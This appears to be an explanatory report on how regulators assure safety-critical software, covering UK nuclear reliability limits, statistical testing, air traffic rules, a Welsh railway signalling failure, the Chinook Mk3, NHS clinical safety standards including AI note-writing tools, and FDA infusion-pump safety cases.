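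The reactor protection at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. To justify this, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system was multiplied by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware that had little in common with the primary system's computers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation still expects a simple hardware backup where one computer system cannot provide enough reliability, though it may accept two different computer systems as a special case.

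### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level is the grade of rigour or reliability required of a safety function, based on the risk the function controls. The international standard IEC 61508 has four levels, with level 4 the strictest. Car electronics have a related scheme, graded A to D. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, each IEC 61508 level corresponds to a range of probabilities of failure when needed. For a function that works continuously, such as signalling, the range is of dangerous failures per hour.

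Engineers can often use component failure rates to calculate whether hardware meets its target. They have no comparable data for new software, so the safety integrity level instead determines how rigorously they must specify, write, review and test it. This approach has long been disputed because nobody has shown that software written by level 4 methods will fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

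Defenders of these methods reply that testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of 11 organisations from nine countries, calls it widely accepted that an assessment must go beyond the finished code. The task force wants evidence about the product, the process that produced it and the competence of the people involved. Critics answer that a competent team can follow every step of the process and still build the wrong software if the specification is wrong.

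ONR gives a rigorous process some credit, but less than the standard's figures might suggest.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed, under IEC 61508 | ONR's starting point for software built to this level | Best claim ONR will normally accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Not used | Not used |
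| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A company that has used level 2 methods therefore starts with the weakest claim in the level 2 range. To claim 1 in 1,000, it needs a hardware analysis that meets that figure and an especially strong case for the software. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to any single computer-based safety system, although ONR would consider a better figure if software engineering improved enough to support one.

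### The two-legged approach

ONR expects the case for a computer-based safety system to have two parts. The first, "production excellence", shows that the supplier did good work at every stage, from the specification to the installed system. In the second, "independent confidence-building", people independent of the supplier examine the finished product, preferably using different methods.

One example is a computer that must shut down a reactor when the coolant gets too hot. To demonstrate production excellence, the supplier would show that it followed recognised standards, managed quality properly and had people other than the designers test every function. After installation, the whole system would run on site for an extended period, perhaps 12 months for a reactor's most important safety system, before the radioactive stage of commissioning began.

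For independent confidence-building, a separate team might use a different tool from the supplier's to examine the source code without running it, a technique called static analysis. The team would also check the design process and judge whether the supplier's tests covered the specification. The amount of work depends on the system's importance. A design review may be enough for a minor system, while a major one needs several kinds of code analysis.

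ONR has rules to stop evidence in one leg from hiding a weakness in the other. If the supplier's process had gaps, the company must add checks aimed at those gaps, and it cannot simply count those checks again as independent evidence. The independent team must normally work on the final version, after the supplier has finished its checks and corrections.

If the independent team finds many faults, the company must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. A process that let through 50 known faults has probably let through others, so fixing those 50 does not show that the software is safe enough.

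Static analysis needs the source code, which the supplier of an off-the-shelf product may not want to release. ONR expects companies to make reasonable efforts to obtain the code for systems of every class, and to justify any failure to do so.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software considers its positions applicable to AI, including machine learning. The principle of examining both product and process is easy to apply to AI. Static analysis is less promising, because learned behaviour is hard to trace to particular instructions.

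### How many tests are enough?

Statistical testing can support a claim about reliability more directly. Engineers run the system through many realistic demands, chosen at random, and count the failures. If there are none, a short calculation shows how reliable they can claim the system is.

Call the probability of failure on each demand *p*, and the confidence required *C*.

- The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*.
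- The chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
- For confidence *C*, a system that only just misses the target should have at most a 1 − *C* chance of passing them all, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 1 − *C*.
- Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

For a target of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, this is ln(0.01) / ln(0.999), or 4,603 tests.

| Probability of failure to rule out | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
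|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

ONR expects 95% to 99% confidence when a company justifies a safety system. It accepts 50% for the best estimates that go into a model of the whole plant's risk.

"99% confidence" means that software with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or worse would have at most a 1% chance of passing all 46,050 tests. It does not mean that the software has a 99% chance of being good enough. To estimate that chance, an engineer would also need a view of how likely the software was to be good enough before the tests, which is one reason why evidence about the process still matters.

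If each test takes ten minutes, 46,050 tests take about 320 days on one machine. Even a program that fails once in 100,000 demands, which is ten times better than the target, has a 37% chance of failing at least once during the tests. If it fails, the engineers must correct the fault and test the revised version. Strictly, the count starts again from zero, because the revised version is a different program.

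The formula also rests on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The tests match the demands of real use, in the right proportions | Engineers misjudge how the plant behaves, or its use changes |
| One test does not affect the next | Data left over from earlier tests changes the result |
| Somebody can recognise a wrong answer | The person or program judging the results relies on the same mistaken specification |
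| The tested system is the one in service | An update, a different setting or different hardware |
| The system responds to separate demands | The system controls something continuously |

Engineers can meet the second assumption by returning the system to the same state before every test. But they would then need a separate long-running test to find faults that build up over weeks of running, such as memory that slowly fills.

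Random tests that match real use can miss rare events. If one kind of emergency makes up 1 in 100,000 demands, there is a 63% chance it will never appear in 46,050 random tests. The formula gives every failure the same weight, so it offers little protection if that emergency would also kill the most people. Engineers therefore need to test for particular dangers as well as run random tests.

For a system that works continuously, engineers can count hours instead of demands. Signalling has a target of no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. To show with 99% confidence that it meets this target, engineers would have to run it for about 525,000 years without a dangerous failure. ONR therefore treats statistical testing as support for a case that rests mainly on engineering analysis.

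### Objectives for air traffic software

The CAA approaches the problem by specifying what the evidence must show. Its software requirements, known as SW 01, form part of the CAA's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019). Take a system that displays aircraft positions to controllers. Under SW 01, the air traffic provider needs arguments and evidence for five things:

- **Valid requirements.** The safety requirements are the right ones. For instance, they say how old a position can be before the screen must warn the controller.
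- **Satisfaction.** The software meets those requirements.
- **Traceability.** Reviewers can follow each requirement through the design into the software.
- **Non-interference.** Other functions, such as compiling traffic statistics, cannot disrupt the safety functions.
- **Consistency.** All the evidence relates to the version and settings that will go into service.

SW 01 grades the evidence through "assurance evidence levels", but does not prescribe how the developer produces it. AdaCore, which sells software tools, explains on its page *CAP670 / SW01* that developers can use other standards, such as the one for software on board aircraft. The approach suits air traffic providers that buy equipment designed for another country's rules. It also addresses the critics' complaint about process, because a provider has to argue that the specification itself is right. ONR covers many of the same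 points, but says more about who should check the software and how.

The CAA made SW 01 mandatory in December 2002, according to its *Guidance on Reasoning that SW 01 does not apply to a Change* (2009). Regulation 2017/373, which covers changes to the whole air traffic system, has since repealed a 2008 European regulation on air traffic software. But the CAA kept SW 01 in the 2019 edition of its requirements and was still amending that document in March 2026. The CAA also lists its guidance on using off-the-shelf equipment, *AMC to CAP 670 SW 01* (2010), as current.

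### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian Coast

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has no conventional trackside signals. Since 2011, a control centre at Machynlleth has sent drivers instructions and speed limits by radio. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) explains how the system lost these limits.

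Late on 19 October the main signalling computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year in situations its programmers had not foreseen. The restart wiped the temporary limits from its memory. A second computer should have reloaded them but did not, probably because its database was corrupt. Before letting trains run, the signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list. The screen showed every limit with a green flag, even though the signalling computer no longer held them.

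The next morning three trains passed without their drivers reporting a problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported that the cab display was wrong.

The main computer was designed to safety integrity level 4, but the one that reloaded the limits was designed only to level 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to compensate for the lower level. That check could work only if the screen showed the limits the main computer held. But a single piece of software both reloaded the limits and updated the screen. When it failed, the limits disappeared from the main computer, but the screen still showed them.

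The engineers had come close to preventing this, because their hazard log required the screen always to agree with the main computer. But neither of the specifications drawn up from the system's needs said that the information had to reach the screen by a separate route. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software specification, and its team in Spain, which wrote the software, probably never knew a separate route was necessary. The test listed against the requirement did not check what would happen if the software failed. A reviewer could have traced the hazard to a requirement and the requirement to a test without noticing that anything was missing.

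The independent check failed too. Ansaldo had based the reloading system on one it was developing for a French high-speed line. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for proof that somebody had independently assessed the French version, and gave this request its most serious grade. Ansaldo replied that the product had no safety case of its own because the French railway had not required one. It sent the French railway's review of the wider signalling system instead, and the assessor closed the matter.

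The French system was still unfinished then. Its designers later moved the temporary limits into memory that survives a restart so that track workers would not have to check them each time, and this also happened to remove the danger. Ansaldo did not make the same change in Wales because it trusted the signallers' check. Network Rail, the customer, also reviewed the documents, but RAIB thought it probably lacked the experience to do so rigorously enough.

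RAIB concluded that a rigorous safety case for the reloading system would probably have exposed the fault. That depends heavily on the rigour, because the existing documents contained the right requirement and nobody noticed that the design violated it.

Years of service would not have settled the question either. The system restarted 10 to 12 times a year, and had done so roughly 70 times since 2011. By the formula above, even 70 restarts without a failure would show only, with 99% confidence, that the chance of a restart failing was below about 6%.

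The exact cause remains uncertain because staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while getting trains running again. Ansaldo's successor had to reverse-engineer the software to find out how it worked. RAIB made five recommendations, including a mandatory procedure for Network Rail to follow when it buys safety-critical software. The last two stayed open until March 2024, as Stewart (2024) told RAIB on behalf of the rail regulator in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*.

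### The Chinooks that could not fly in cloud

Several organisations accepted inadequate evidence on the Cambrian line, whereas the Ministry of Defence lacked the evidence it needed for the Chinook Mk3 helicopter. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) reports that in 1995 the ministry decided to spend £259 million on eight Chinooks with longer range and better night-flying equipment. It could not afford the fully digital cockpit that the Dutch air force had chosen, so it settled for a mixture of digital displays and older instruments.

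The contract did not require anyone to analyse the cockpit software against British defence standards. The ministry thought it could base a safety case on the cockpit's similarity to the Dutch one. But the mixture of old and new made the cockpit unique, so the argument failed.

The ministry had accepted all eight helicopters by December 2001, and they met the contract. But the ministry could not show that the flight instruments met its standards, so pilots had to stay above 500 feet and clear of cloud, where they could fly by looking outside. The helicopters could therefore be used only for limited trials. One of the main contractors later offered access to some of the software data. The National Audit Office warned that analysing the software would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because its design did not suit the available techniques.

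The ministry first planned to make the Mk3 cockpit acceptable, but progress was slow. In 2007, it decided to convert the aircraft to the older Mk2 standard because it needed more helicopters in Afghanistan. The National Audit Office's *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* puts the total cost at about £422 million.

The software may have been perfectly safe, but there was not enough evidence to show it. With the Mk3s grounded, the ministry flew special operations at night in other Chinooks, fitted with extra equipment that made them harder to fly. The UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) describes the use of this equipment as a key risk to their airworthiness. Refusing to clear the Mk3 was still reasonable, but it moved some of the risk to other crews.

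Nuclear regulators try to avoid this situation. Under the common position of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, the regulator and the company must agree at the start of a project what evidence the company will produce, when, and how it will support the safety case. With a similar agreement in 1995, the ministry would probably have learned that it needed access to the software in time to make access a condition of the purchase.

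## Health software in the NHS

When an NHS hospital in England installs a patient-record or prescribing system, the company that made it and the hospital should each write a safety case. Two national standards, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software, set out what the cases must contain. These standards apply to the software as a product, whereas the other British regimes cover software as part of a reactor, a railway or a helicopter. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) found both safety cases for only 17% of the systems on which NHS organisations supplied figures.

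### From the National Programme to national standards

In the early 2000s the government began computerising the NHS in England through the National Programme for IT. Before the main systems were installed, the Department of Health and the National Patient Safety Agency asked Mark Bolt, a risk specialist at DNV, to examine how the programme dealt with safety. *Lessons from NHS Connecting for Health* (Baker and Harrison, 2011) summarises his 2004 report, which found that the programme had no formal risk assessment or formal system for managing clinical safety, and relied on clinicians to deal with safety problems by instinct. The report remained unpublished, but an official from the patient safety agency said it gave the programme "more Cs than Bs", according to Digital Health's *Patient safety becomes priority for NHS IT*.

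Connecting for Health, the body that ran the programme, appointed Maureen Baker to lead its work on clinical safety. Its article in Health Business, *Safety first for NHS IT systems*, describes the system it set up. The supplier had to produce an assessment of the hazards, a safety case explaining how it would reduce the risks, and a closure report with evidence that it had done so. A group of clinicians and safety engineers reviewed all three and issued a certificate if they were satisfied. From 2005, the programme put no system into use without one. The method followed the principles of IEC 61508, the standard behind safety integrity levels.

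By March 2011 the group had issued more than 250 certificates. Baker and Harrison, who both worked on the scheme, cited the absence of serious incidents up to then as support for it. But a later review of 850 incidents reported between 2005 and 2011 linked 3% of them to patient harm, including three deaths. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless all three deaths came to light after March 2011. The review does not show that the certificates were useless, because nobody has figures for the same systems without them.

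The first national standards appeared in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018. *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) describes the review of incidents and says that the standards draw on practice in safety-critical industries, most notably Defence Standard 00-56. The standards' sequence of steps matches ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices.

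The standards do not require a central body to approve a system before a hospital uses it. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* explains that suppliers on some national contracts must still submit their documents for a full assessment. Outside those contracts, each hospital judges the maker's safety case and then its own.

### Two safety cases for one system

| | DCB0129 | DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The maker | The organisation that uses the system |
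| Question | Is the product safe as designed? | Is it safe here, with these staff, patients and other systems? |
| Number | One for each product | One for each organisation that uses the product |
| Period covered | Development, later changes and withdrawal | Installation, use, updates and withdrawal |

Both authors follow the same steps. Each writes a clinical risk management plan that sets out who is responsible and how they will judge risk. The author then describes the system and the care it supports, looks for hazards, and estimates how likely each one is to harm a patient and how serious the harm would be. The author records the results in a hazard log, along with the controls for each hazard, and uses this material in the clinical safety case report to argue that the system is safe enough.

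A clinical safety officer leads the work on each side and must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, nurse or social worker, with training in digital safety. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, this training typically takes only 9 to 12 hours, much of it online. They add that officers often have to challenge senior managers during a purchase, which is harder for someone inexperienced.

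An organisation may accept a risk above its own limit if no further control is practicable and the clinical benefits outweigh the risk. This is more permissive than HSE's treatment of unacceptable risk. The difference is reasonable because refusing a new system leaves patients with the risks of the old one. Habli and colleagues give the example of switching from one system to another, when the risk may be high for a time but the new system will be better for patients afterwards.

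The maker cannot control everything that happens on a ward, so it relies on the hospital to provide some of the safety controls. It must tell the hospital which ones, and must share its safety case report. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, advises hospitals to always ask for the report and to put these "transferred" controls in place.

### A prescribing system that shows the wrong patient

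*Developing a Safety Case for Electronic Prescribing* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2019) describes a safety case developed for a system in three teaching hospitals. Over eight workshops, a group of doctors, nurses, pharmacists, engineers and researchers divided prescribing hazards into five categories, including selecting the wrong patient. They then examined another category in detail, sorting its causes into technology, people and working conditions.

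The same method works for an invented case in which a doctor prescribes for one patient while looking at another's record. Part of the hazard log might look like this:

| Cause | Control | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows one patient's name above another's drug chart | The software allows only one open record at a time | Maker |
| The doctor picks the wrong one of two patients called Jones | The software can warn of similar names | Maker builds it; hospital switches it on |
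| A colleague leaves a record open on a shared computer | Staff check the patient's wristband before prescribing | Hospital |
| Another hospital system sends the wrong patient number | Staff test the connection with fictional patients before launch | Hospital |

The maker can provide the first control itself, and should list the second and third in its report as transferred controls. The hospital has to find the fourth cause itself, because the maker doesn't know which other systems the hospital runs. If the hospital never reads the maker's report, it may leave the warning switched off without anyone noticing.

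The hospital then estimates the risk. Suppose its doctors write a million prescriptions a year and use the wrong record for one in 10,000, which makes 100 wrong prescriptions a year. If nurses and pharmacists catch 95 of them, five reach a patient. If one in ten of those does lasting harm, the hospital can expect one such case about every two years.

Habli and colleagues found that organisations often overestimated risk because they rated the likelihood of the hazard, here 100 errors a year, instead of the likelihood of harm. The likelihood of harm depends on how many errors other staff catch. If they catch 80 of the 100 errors instead of 95, a patient suffers lasting harm about twice a year. Hospitals seldom have the data to tell whether staff catch 80 or 95, and usually rely on expert judgement.

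Severity is just as uncertain. Jia and colleagues found it very hard to assess because the harm from a wrong drug depends on the drug, the patient and the state of the ward. In two of their examples, antibiotics given for a viral infection cause no symptoms, but a weekly dose of methotrexate given daily can kill.

The wristband check is probably the weakest control in the log. It depends on busy people remembering to do it, and the hospital encourages it mainly through training. Practitioners told Habli and colleagues that training was the most common control and a weak one. The drug chart of another elderly patient called Jones may well look plausible, and one clinician pointed out that staff easily spot results that are obviously wrong but find it harder when the results are "wrong but plausible".

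### What the law requires

The standards have their legal basis in section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which lets the government and NHS England publish "information standards". Parliament has strengthened the section twice, but the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 still carry the original, weaker duty.

| In force from | What changed | Effect on the current standards |
|---|---|---|
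| April 2013 | Health and care bodies must "have regard to" information standards | This duty still applies |
| 7 July 2025 | Health and care bodies must comply with standards issued under the new powers | None until someone reissues them |
| 5 February 2026 | Standards can also bind IT suppliers | None until someone reissues them |

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* confirms this position and says that future revisions are likely to use the stronger powers. NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* explains that an organisation required to "have regard" to a standard must consider it but may depart from it with a justification. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the 2012 Act attached no consequences to non-compliance.

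Until February 2026 the section did not cover software makers as such. They have followed DCB0129 mainly because NHS buyers ask for it, and it forms part of the NHS's criteria for assessing digital products. NHS England's guidance, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls DCB0129 "legally required" and says developers cannot put a product on the market without meeting it. This overstates what the statute requires, although hospitals should refuse to buy products that do not meet the standard.

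Once NHS England or the government reissues the standards under the new powers, the Secretary of State will be able to do much more:

- demand information from an organisation to check whether it complies
- fine private health and care providers that do not
- give an IT supplier written notice to comply, allowing at least 28 days
- publish a statement naming a supplier suspected of breaking a standard, after hearing its side

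The Act also allows for an accreditation scheme for health software. The definition of an IT supplier is broad, and Bevan Brittan's *New information standards for health and social care* (2025) notes that it includes providers of devices and services.

The fines will not apply to NHS trusts, the public bodies that run most hospitals. Trusts must instead comply with mandatory standards as a condition of their licence to provide services. They reported 97% of the systems that Oskrochi and colleagues counted, so the standards' effect will depend largely on whether anyone enforces that condition.

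### How many systems have safety cases

Oskrochi and colleagues were the first to measure compliance, sending freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 reported a total of 14,747 systems in use. This total counts a product used by ten hospitals ten times, because each hospital needs its own safety case.

| Safety cases on record | Share of systems | Number |
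|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% | 1,612 of 9,292 |
| Maker's only | 8.7% | 746 of 8,560 |
| User organisation's only | 4.6% | 415 of 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 of 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question. In the median trust, 24.5% of systems had both safety cases. Sixteen organisations had no safety cases for any system, and 13 had both for every system. The largest fully compliant trust had 50 systems, so organisations other than the smallest can comply.

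News reports gave a figure of more than 10,000 systems without any safety case. That figure is an extrapolation of the 70.1% to all 14,747 systems. The organisations that gave complete answers reported 5,982 systems without one.

The true rate could be higher or lower. Some makers had probably written safety cases that the hospitals never requested or failed to keep, but organisations that could not answer may have had worse records than those that could. Trusts also differed in what they counted. Some reported three systems, and one reported 1,115. One organisation thought the standards covered only its five core patient-record systems.

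Some organisations explained the gaps in their replies. One did not ask for DCB0129 documents when it bought software because it assumed suppliers would provide them, and it did not record whether they had. Another began its safety work only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Others waited for an upgrade or a serious incident before assessing an old system, although a safety case is meant to address hazards before they cause harm.

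### Does a missing safety case mean danger?

Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, accepts that hospitals apply the standards inconsistently but objects to treating the figures as a measure of danger. Pavard argues that staff already know the risks of many old systems and manage them in their daily work, so writing a safety case now might add only paperwork. Pavard also opposes a call for more clinical safety officers, because appointing them would take clinicians away from patients and nobody has published evidence that it improves outcomes. Pavard's firm, 8fold, sells help with the standards, so it would lose some work if hospitals applied them more narrowly, though its customers would save money.

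Leaders of NHS digital safety networks took the findings more seriously. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, called them "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. He said that hospitals were adding technology faster than they were adding people to check it.

Pavard is right that the study did not measure harm. It did not record how dangerous each system could be, so it counted a prescribing system the same as a minor one. The argument about old systems is less convincing. The same council had said in 2024 that systems with years of trouble-free use probably carried less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues replied by citing faults that had gone unnoticed or uncorrected for years. An error in software that calculates the risk of heart disease lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people.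 A fault in the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. In both cases the software had appeared to be working, as the Nimrod had during its decades of service with the RAF.

Pavard's complaint about duplication is stronger. If 100 hospitals install the same prescribing system, 100 safety officers may record the same training and network requirements. Oskrochi and colleagues also want hospitals to share their assessments, and propose a central database of makers' safety cases. Sharing would save time on common hazards and free officers to look for local ones, such as the faulty connection in the prescribing example. But it could also make it easier for hospitals to copy assessments, which they already do too much.

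Habli and colleagues had found this problem several years earlier. They held three workshops with 34 practitioners in 2016, and safety experts at NHS Digital, the body then responsible for the standards, reviewed 20 safety case reports. The standards had given people a systematic method and brought clinicians into the work. But many hazards were described too vaguely to be useful, such as "wrong prescription", and hospitals often took over the maker's hazard log without adapting it. Teams did the analysis as "a tick box exercise", too late to influence the design. It was often unclear who had accepted the remaining risk. Senior managers were accountable but had little involvement in the analysis and usually relied on the safety officer's advice.

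NHS Digital chose both the participants and the reports, and two of its staff were among the paper's five authors. It had also received all 20 reports for formal review, so they may well have been better than reports that only a hospital had seen. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess quality, but they too mention safety cases copied from templates or from other organisations. The 17% therefore counts documents regardless of quality, and the share of systems with a good safety case on both sides is probably lower.

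### Where medical device law comes in

Some health software is also a medical device, and its maker has to follow medical device law as well. Whether the NHS standards apply depends on where the software runs, as Shahidipour explains:

| Software | Example | Do the NHS standards apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a physical device | The program inside an insulin pump | No |
| A device in its own right, within a health IT system | A drug interaction checker in a prescribing system | Yes |
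| A device in its own right, used separately | A checker that runs as a separate app | No |

A maker covered by both regimes can reuse much of its ISO 14971 work for DCB0129, but still needs a clinical safety officer and a clinical safety case report. The largest practical difference for the hospital is that DCB0129 requires the maker to share its safety case report. Under ISO 14971, the maker can keep its risk analysis to itself and need only disclose the remaining risks, for example in the instructions.

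Under this division, a hospital is entitled to the safety case report for an interaction checker inside its prescribing system, but not for the same checker in a separate app. Device law still covers the app, but the hospital has less information to judge whether the app is safe to use on its wards.

### AI that writes the notes

Some doctors now use ambient voice technology, the NHS's term for AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The standards cover products that provide electronic information for health and social care, and NHS guidance narrows this to products that influence direct care in "real-time or near-real-time". A tool whose draft goes into the patient's record should normally be covered, because the next clinician will act on it. The guidance's wording is somewhat open to interpretation, and Pavard reports that organisations reach different conclusions about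 identical systems.

Whether such a tool is also a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A tool that only transcribes speech is less likely to count as one than a tool that suggests a diagnosis.

A draft might say that a patient is not allergic to penicillin when she has said that she is. The maker's likely control is to have the doctor read and approve every draft, and the maker transfers responsibility for this check to the hospital. The check has the same weakness as the wristband check, because the false sentence is fluent and plausible. Careful reading also takes up some of the time that hospitals buy these tools to save.

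The maker could support its case by comparing draft notes with recordings of the consultations. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes contain a serious error, it would need to check 2,995 notes and find no such errors. It would have to repeat the test after each update to the AI model. The hospital would also need to know whether the test recordings resembled its own consultations in accents, background noise and medical specialties.

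The standards require makers and hospitals to reassess a product when it changes, but they give little guidance on questions like these. NHS England acknowledges that AI and ambient voice tools bring new kinds of risk that the current standards do not adequately address. Oskrochi and colleagues warn that adding generative AI to a service where so few systems have full safety cases is "a recipe for potential disaster". They did not examine AI tools separately, so their results do not show whether hospitals check these tools more or less carefully than other software.

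### The national review

NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with makers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory, and they found no other standard that could replace these two. Participants widely supported lighter requirements for low-risk products, which would address one of Pavard's complaints. All the groups identified important gaps, including AI and how complex systems affect one another. They also considered current enforcement too weak, and called for better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards.

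NHS England then consulted the public from 29 June to 11 September 2026 through its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026). The 41 questions cover whether the standards should apply to medical devices, whether people without a clinical registration could become safety officers, and whether an old system could be exempt from some requirements because it has been in use for years. NHS England has promised to publish a response explaining how it proposes to revise the standards.

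NHS England says that changes to the standards themselves will probably come from answers to the second section of the questionnaire, which covers matters such as scope, risk tiers and documents. The questions about AI, compliance and oversight are in the third, optional section, and the one about AI is only whether the implementation guidance should cover it. Hospitals and manufacturers could therefore get new advice on AI without any new requirement to follow it.

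## What the FDA asks of infusion-pump makers

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as painkillers, insulin or liquid food into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Since 2010 the FDA has asked manufacturers to include a safety case, which it calls a safety assurance case, when they apply to sell a new or modified pump. The idea came partly from Britain, and the FDA's guidance refers readers to Defence Standard 00-56 and to Tim Kelly's research at York. But the FDA had to fit safety cases into a system in which it compares each new device with an older one and does not normally ask for an argument that the device is safe.

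### The 510(k) route

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Gaffney (2014), in *Tired of Problems With Infusion Pumps*, explains that some class I devices need only meet established standards, while makers of class III devices must provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most infusion pumps are in class II. To sell one, the maker normally submits a 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

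A 510(k) must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA action on a premarket notification* also requires data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016) notes that makers usually do not have to submit clinical data. If the FDA finds the device not equivalent, the maker cannot sell it under the 510(k) and may have to seek premarket approval, the more demanding route for class III. In the 2013 financial year the FDA cleared 2,895 devices through 510(k)s and gave only 44 premarket approvals, according to figures quoted by the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro.

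If an old pump occasionally fails to sound its alarm when the tube is blocked, a new pump that fails equally often could be substantially equivalent to it. In a safety case, the maker would have to explain why any such failures are acceptable. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that judging equivalence generally does not require evidence that a device is safe or effective. The institute recommended replacing the 510(k) process. The National Law Review's *IOM Report Reform 510(k) Device Clearance Process and Beyond* did not expect the process to be replaced, and it has not been. Shapiro defends comparison with a predicate as the right review for most devices.

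The FDA says it asks for a safety case because nearly every new pump differs technically from its predicate, so the maker has to show that the new pump is as safe. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement to the White House budget office, gives another reason. When makers change part of a pump, they typically analyse the effect on that part. A new keypad might pass all its own tests but send signals that the existing software misreads. A safety case for the whole pump should make such problems easier to spot.

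The FDA has not fully settled what the safety case should show. In the statement to the budget office, the case is meant to show that the pump is "comparably safe", which suits a 510(k), but in the final guidance it is meant to show that the pump "adequately addresses hazards". A pump that is only as safe as a flawed predicate might not meet the second standard. In the guidance, the FDA also asks for a table comparing the pump with its predicate, so the maker has to prepare both kinds of argument.

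### Why pumps came first

From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received over 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps. The Federal Register (2010) classifies about 1% of them as deaths, 32% as serious injuries and 64% as malfunctions. This amounts to roughly 560 reported deaths, but makers must report any event in which their device may have contributed to a death, so the figure does not show how many people the pumps killed. It should also be compared with the number of pumps, since American hospitals and other care providers had more than two million in 2006.

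Recalls are better evidence of faulty design. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counts 87 over the same five years, 14 of them in the most serious category, for devices whose use has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The problems were not confined to one manufacturer or type of pump.

Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong, and others sounded one for no reason. On one model, a software fault called "key bounce" sometimes registered a single keystroke as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a nurse enters 150, meaning pounds, and the pump treats it as kilograms, a dose based on weight will be 2.2 times what it should be. Pump housings also broke in routine use, batteries failed early and a few pumps caught fire.

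Makers sometimes reported the cause of a problem as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of these cases to design faults that the makers could have foreseen. The FDA had been dealing with failures one at a time, and acknowledged that this had not worked.

### From the draft to the final guidance

In April 2010 the FDA asked pump makers for safety cases in draft guidance. It wrote to all of them to suggest early meetings, and offered to examine their software before they applied. It planned to turn the draft into a "special control", a binding rule for a type of class II device. Manufacturers would then have had to follow the recommendations or do something equivalent.

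The draft was not yet officially in effect, but makers soon began submitting safety cases. In August 2010 the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported the FDA's view that the first attempts had not been particularly successful (*Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*). Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed pumps, also acknowledged that preparing the cases was slowing down applications (The Gray Sheet, *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*).

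Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Recommendations on 510(k) Reform and Use of Science* reports that an FDA working group had meanwhile suggested considering safety cases for 510(k)s in general. The FDA first tried the idea in a pilot on infusion pumps. The FDA's *Accomplishments* says the pilot began on 31 March 2011, although the 30 applications it covered dated from April 2010 to August 2012.

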